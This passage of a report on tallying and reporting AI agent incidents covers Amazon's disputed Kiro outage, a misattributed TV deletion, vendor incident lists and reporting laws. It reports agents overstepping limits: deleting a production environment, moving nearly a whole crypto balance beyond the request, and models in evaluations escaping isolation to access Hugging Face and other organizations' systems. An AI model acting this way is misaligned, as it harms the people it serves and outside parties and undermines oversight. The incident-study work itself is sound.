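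The newspaper's sources also described another disruption involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon. The two sides therefore seem to agree that it happened but disagree about whether it involved AWS. Neither side has described it in any detail, so a coder should enter one AWS outage and keep the other event as a lead.

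Some details changed in later accounts. Reuters placed both outages in December, but according to GeekWire's summary, the newspaper's sources said only that they happened in recent months. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records two AWS outages and "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, but the newspaper's sources had said that engineers allowed the changes.

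The incident can be both a "user error" and an "AI error". Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role, a set of permissions, could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. That supports counting the role as a cause, since Kiro needed those permissions to delete the environment. But the role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had repaired the environment instead. If the newspaper's account of the deletion is right, both the misconfigured role and Kiro's deletion of the environment meet the test for a contributing factor.

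Amazon's argument would rule out AI as a cause only if engineers with the same role and the same problem were just as likely to delete the environment. Amazon could test this with the replication method described earlier, by repeatedly giving copies of the environment to Kiro and to engineers and comparing how often each deleted it. It has published no such comparison.

The layered coding scheme puts the agent's decision to delete in the first layer, marked as disputed, the excessive permissions in the second, and the missing review in the third. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's tools had the permissions of a human operator and could make changes without anyone's approval. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. "User error" covers parts of the second and third layers,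 but the phrase fits poorly because the user, the agent and the cloud service all belonged to Amazon.

Amazon's explanation that a misconfigured role caused the outage fits its commercial interests. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent weekly use of its AI tool and tracked adoption closely. A misconfigured role is embarrassing but easy to fix, and admitting to it does less harm to sales than admitting that an agent deletes working systems. The newspaper's sources may also have had motives, such as resentment of the usage target. Amazon has not published its own review of the event, which would settle most of the dispute.

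A similar argument followed in March, after several failures of Amazon's retail website. Amazon published its second public correction of the newspaper on March 11, according to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". Two paragraphs later, it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, then by Amazon's own account the tool contributed to the outage. The coding scheme's value for this role is "gave advice that a person carried out". Amazon also wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, which is consistent with that value.

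Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The deletion could have hidden an inconvenient cause or corrected an overstatement. Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI is consistent with a correction, but Amazon would benefit from hiding the cause. Researchers who obtain such a document should record the version and date for each cause they take from it.

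### The television season that no agent deleted

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about any AI involvement.

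The claim that an AI agent had deleted an entire TV season spread faster than the doubts about it. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already called the claim disputed on October 14. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) carried it in the headline that same day, as did Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* (2026) two days later. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) contradicts itself. Its subheading gives TV4's explanation, human error and a failed backup, but its text says an agent deleted the season.

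TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

Both TV4 and Amazon blamed people. TV4 denied that any agent had touched the files, which can be checked against access logs. Amazon did not deny that engineers had used Kiro, but disputed its importance as a cause. A collection of agent incidents should therefore exclude the TV4 case and include the Kiro outage with its cause marked as disputed. TV4 has not published its investigation, so the exclusion relies on a company's word, but the only evidence that an agent was involved is anonymous. The explanation of human error and a broken backup also reflects poorly on the broadcaster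 and its supplier, which makes it somewhat more credible.

The story also suggests that news coverage biases comparisons between agents and people. A production company that loses a season through an employee's mistake would rarely make news in other countries, but this one did because an agent was supposedly responsible. News archives will contain a larger share of the deletions by agents than of similar deletions by people, so anyone who uses them to compare the two will overestimate the danger from agents.

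### Lists made by companies that sell protection

In May 2026, Cyera, which sells software that protects companies' data, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the security press, AI safety research and community threads. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies, of which 188 form the headline number.

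The article defines the 188 in two ways. In one place they are incidents in which autonomous systems directly harmed an organization without an outside attacker. In another they are cases that directly involved companies' production environments. An agent that runs up a large bill on a test system meets the first definition but not the second. The categories do not resolve the question, because they add up to neither total:

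| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails and raised privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disruption of services and physical systems | 30 |
| Silent damage to data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| Total | 218 |

An incident could belong to several categories, which would explain a total above 188, but Halamish and Tokarev do not mention any overlap. The list also includes systems very different from coding agents, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a Sears customer service chatbot whose records were publicly accessible.

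Some descriptions are out of date or one-sided. Halamish and Tokarev report that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had announced a full recovery. They attribute two AWS outages to agents and leave out Amazon's denial. For one GitHub complaint, they write only that Claude Code went beyond what the user expected. They describe another complaint in more detail. A user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 units of a digital dollar, into another trading account.

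Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to the spread of coding agents and consider the trend alarming. Their article does not estimate how much people used agents, so the increase does not show that individual sessions became more dangerous.

Cyera has a commercial interest in theisssue. The article recommends extending to agents the kinds of data protection that Cyera sells, and two months later Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) linked a series of posts on harmful agents to the launch of a product called Agent Guardian. Cyera's remark that many incidents stay secret makes the market look larger, but it is probably true, since customers tell security companies things they would never publish.

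None of this makes the individual cases unreliable. The GitHub complaints have issue numbers, so anybody can look them up. Researchers can use a vendor's list to find events, then check each one against a better source and apply their own inclusion rules. They should not use its totals, shares or trends. The same caution applies to the Agent Incident Registry, because Kumar and colleagues also work for a security company. However, they attach a source and a quotation to every record, which makes checking much easier.

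### How openness makes a company look worse

Cloud companies have long disclosed failures selectively. AWS has published long, technical accounts of its largest failures, such as the storage outage of 2011 and the DynamoDB failure of 2025, but gave a cause for only 2.1% of the events that Talluri and colleagues collected. A company can leave an outage unexplained unless many people notice it. Amazon would probably have kept the Cost Explorer failure internal if nobody had spoken to a newspaper.

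Companies that disclose more of their failures look less reliable in studies that count public reports. The Cloud Outage Study counted 23 outages a year at one social network, which had announced most of them itself. A less candid service with the same failures would have appeared more reliable. Anthropic is in a similar position because Claude Code has a public issue tracker. All five GitHub complaints that Halamish and Tokarev cite by number concern Claude Code. If Anthropic closed the tracker, Claude Code would look safer in every collection that draws on GitHub.

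For cloud services, researchers can reduce this penalty by comparing only major outages, which users notice whether or not the company announces them. This will not work for most agent incidents, because even a very severe one, such as an agent destroying a company's entire database, can go unnoticed outside the company. It would be fairer to leave the number of reports out of any ranking and judge vendors on how they report, for example on whether they name the model version, give a cause and publish the result of recovery.

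### Pressures on AI laboratories in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the environment connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

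Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* dates the earliest of these incidents to April, about three months before the public heard of it. Anthropic looked for such cases only after a competitor had disclosed one, and it then urged other laboratories to do the same. One company's disclosure can therefore raise the reporting rate of a whole industry, so a jump in reported incidents in late July is weak evidence of what the models did at that time.

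Anthropic also published the number of test runs it had reviewed, which is rare. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 of the reviewed runs, so the three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs. This rate applies only to cybersecurity tests, in which the models were supposed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. It should not be used to estimate how often incidents happen when a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug.

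Constellation Research asks in the title of its piece whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". It could be both. A report that a model broke into three companies advertises the model's ability, and a company that reports its own failures looks more responsible than one that waits for a journalist. But the report also admits to unauthorized access to other people's computers, which few companies would choose to publicize. An outside check is a better guide than guesses about motive. In its later assessment, Anthropic announces an agreement with METR, the evaluation organization, for an independent investigation. Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

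The disclosure of another incident did not depend on Anthropic's willingness to report it. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms this and adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A tester outside the company has less to lose from publishing, although it needs the company's cooperation to access unreleased models.

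Employees face a harsher choice about disclosure. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

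The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, was his job, and that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with it. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged employees from disagreeing openly.

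The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material that it cannot describe without revealing more of it, and the researchers may have stayed within the rules as they understood them. The effect on reporting does not depend entirely on who is right, because employees who cannot tell which conversations with an investigator are safe will have fewer of them. A written permission like the one in Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces that uncertainty if it specifies what employees may share.

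Regulators also add pressure. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, by CBS News (2026), reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, by Axios (2026), reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that Anthropic warned of significant costs.

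Investigators can subpoena records of incidents that a company would never publish, and a company that has hidden a failure from customers risks being accused of deception. But investigators can also use a published postmortem to decide which documents to request. Lawyers who expect an investigation will advise engineers to write less down, which makes the internal record less complete as well. Regulators could weaken the incentive to withhold information by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

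### Would anyone have to report a deleted database?

Several laws and agreements now deal with AI incidents. The table shows how they apply to a case like PocketOS, in which a coding agent deletes a company's production database, customers lose service for a weekend, and nobody is hurt.

| Scheme | Would the deletion have to be reported? | Recipient | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
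| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, for an ordinary coding agent | National market surveillance authority | No public register of reports |
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |
| OECD common reporting framework | No duty, but the event would fit the form | Whoever adopts the form | Depends on the adopter |
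| Paris Call | Only if a signatory considered it serious | Other signatories | Unclear |
| A system modeled on NASA's for aviation | No duty, but people could report it | A neutral body | A version without names |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of establishing a link between the system and the harm. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit, education and policing, or as safety components of regulated products. General coding agents are not on the list. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most uses. The PocketOS deletion would fall outside Article 73 even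 if the rules were in force.

Article 55 of the same act comes a little closer to covering the deletion. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those that drive coding agents, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deletion would have to count as serious harm to property. The act's definition does not mention data, so a developer could reasonably argue either way. The developer would also have to find out about the deletion, which happened on a customer's account at another company.

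California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The PocketOS incident falls far below these thresholds, and even the intrusion at Hugging Face might not qualify. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law exempts reports from public records requests and protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn of catastrophic risks.

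New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Both laws were written for disasters and don't cover incidents such as a lost database, so they are unlikely to give researchers a useful collection of coding agent incidents.

An older law, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may cover the deletion. Under the GDPR, a breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data. The company responsible for the data has to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A European car rental business might well have to report an agent's deletion of its customers' reservations. The authority would normally keep the notification confidential, and the law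 does not require the company to mention that an agent ran the command. Adding a question about this to the notification form would be an easy way to learn about such incidents.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria for the content of a report, seven of them mandatory, but it doesn't require anyone to file one. A shared format would still help by making reports from different countries comparable. For coding agents, it would need extra fields, such as the credential the agent used and the copies of the data that survived.

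Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The agreement sets no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories could all benefit from an alert about a new kind of attack, but they are unlikely to issue one over a lost customer database.

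Aviation has the most developed alternative. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report unsafe events in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but does not receive the reporters' names. NASA analysts read each report, remove identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident or they have a recent violation on their record.

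The design matches the incentives well because NASA cannot punish the reporter and has nothing to sell, and the person who made the mistake gains something by describing it. The same design would suit near misses with coding agents, which hardly anyone reports now. An engineer who stopped an agent just before it dropped a production table could describe the hazard without naming the employer. The report could still name the agent, the model version and the tool, as the aviation database names the type of aircraft.

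Some of aviation's reporting bargain would not carry over to software. Pilots fear losing their licenses, and the FAA can promise not to take them away. Software engineers usually have no license and fear being punished by their employer, so a similar system would need employers to promise not to punish honest reports, or a law that forbids such punishment. Engineers may also be unable to describe an unusual system without revealing whose it is. NASA's system excludes accidents from its protection, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates those separately and publishes its findings.

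A scheme for coding agents could copy this division. Hosting companies and businesses would have to report large losses of production data to a public body, with a short public summary of the cause and the recovery. Engineers could report near misses in confidence. The threshold for mandatory reports could be the number of customers affected or the hours of lost service, so that a company would not first have to decide whether the agent or the user was to blame. Such a public summary could have given Amazon and the Financial Times the same facts in their dispute over Kiro.
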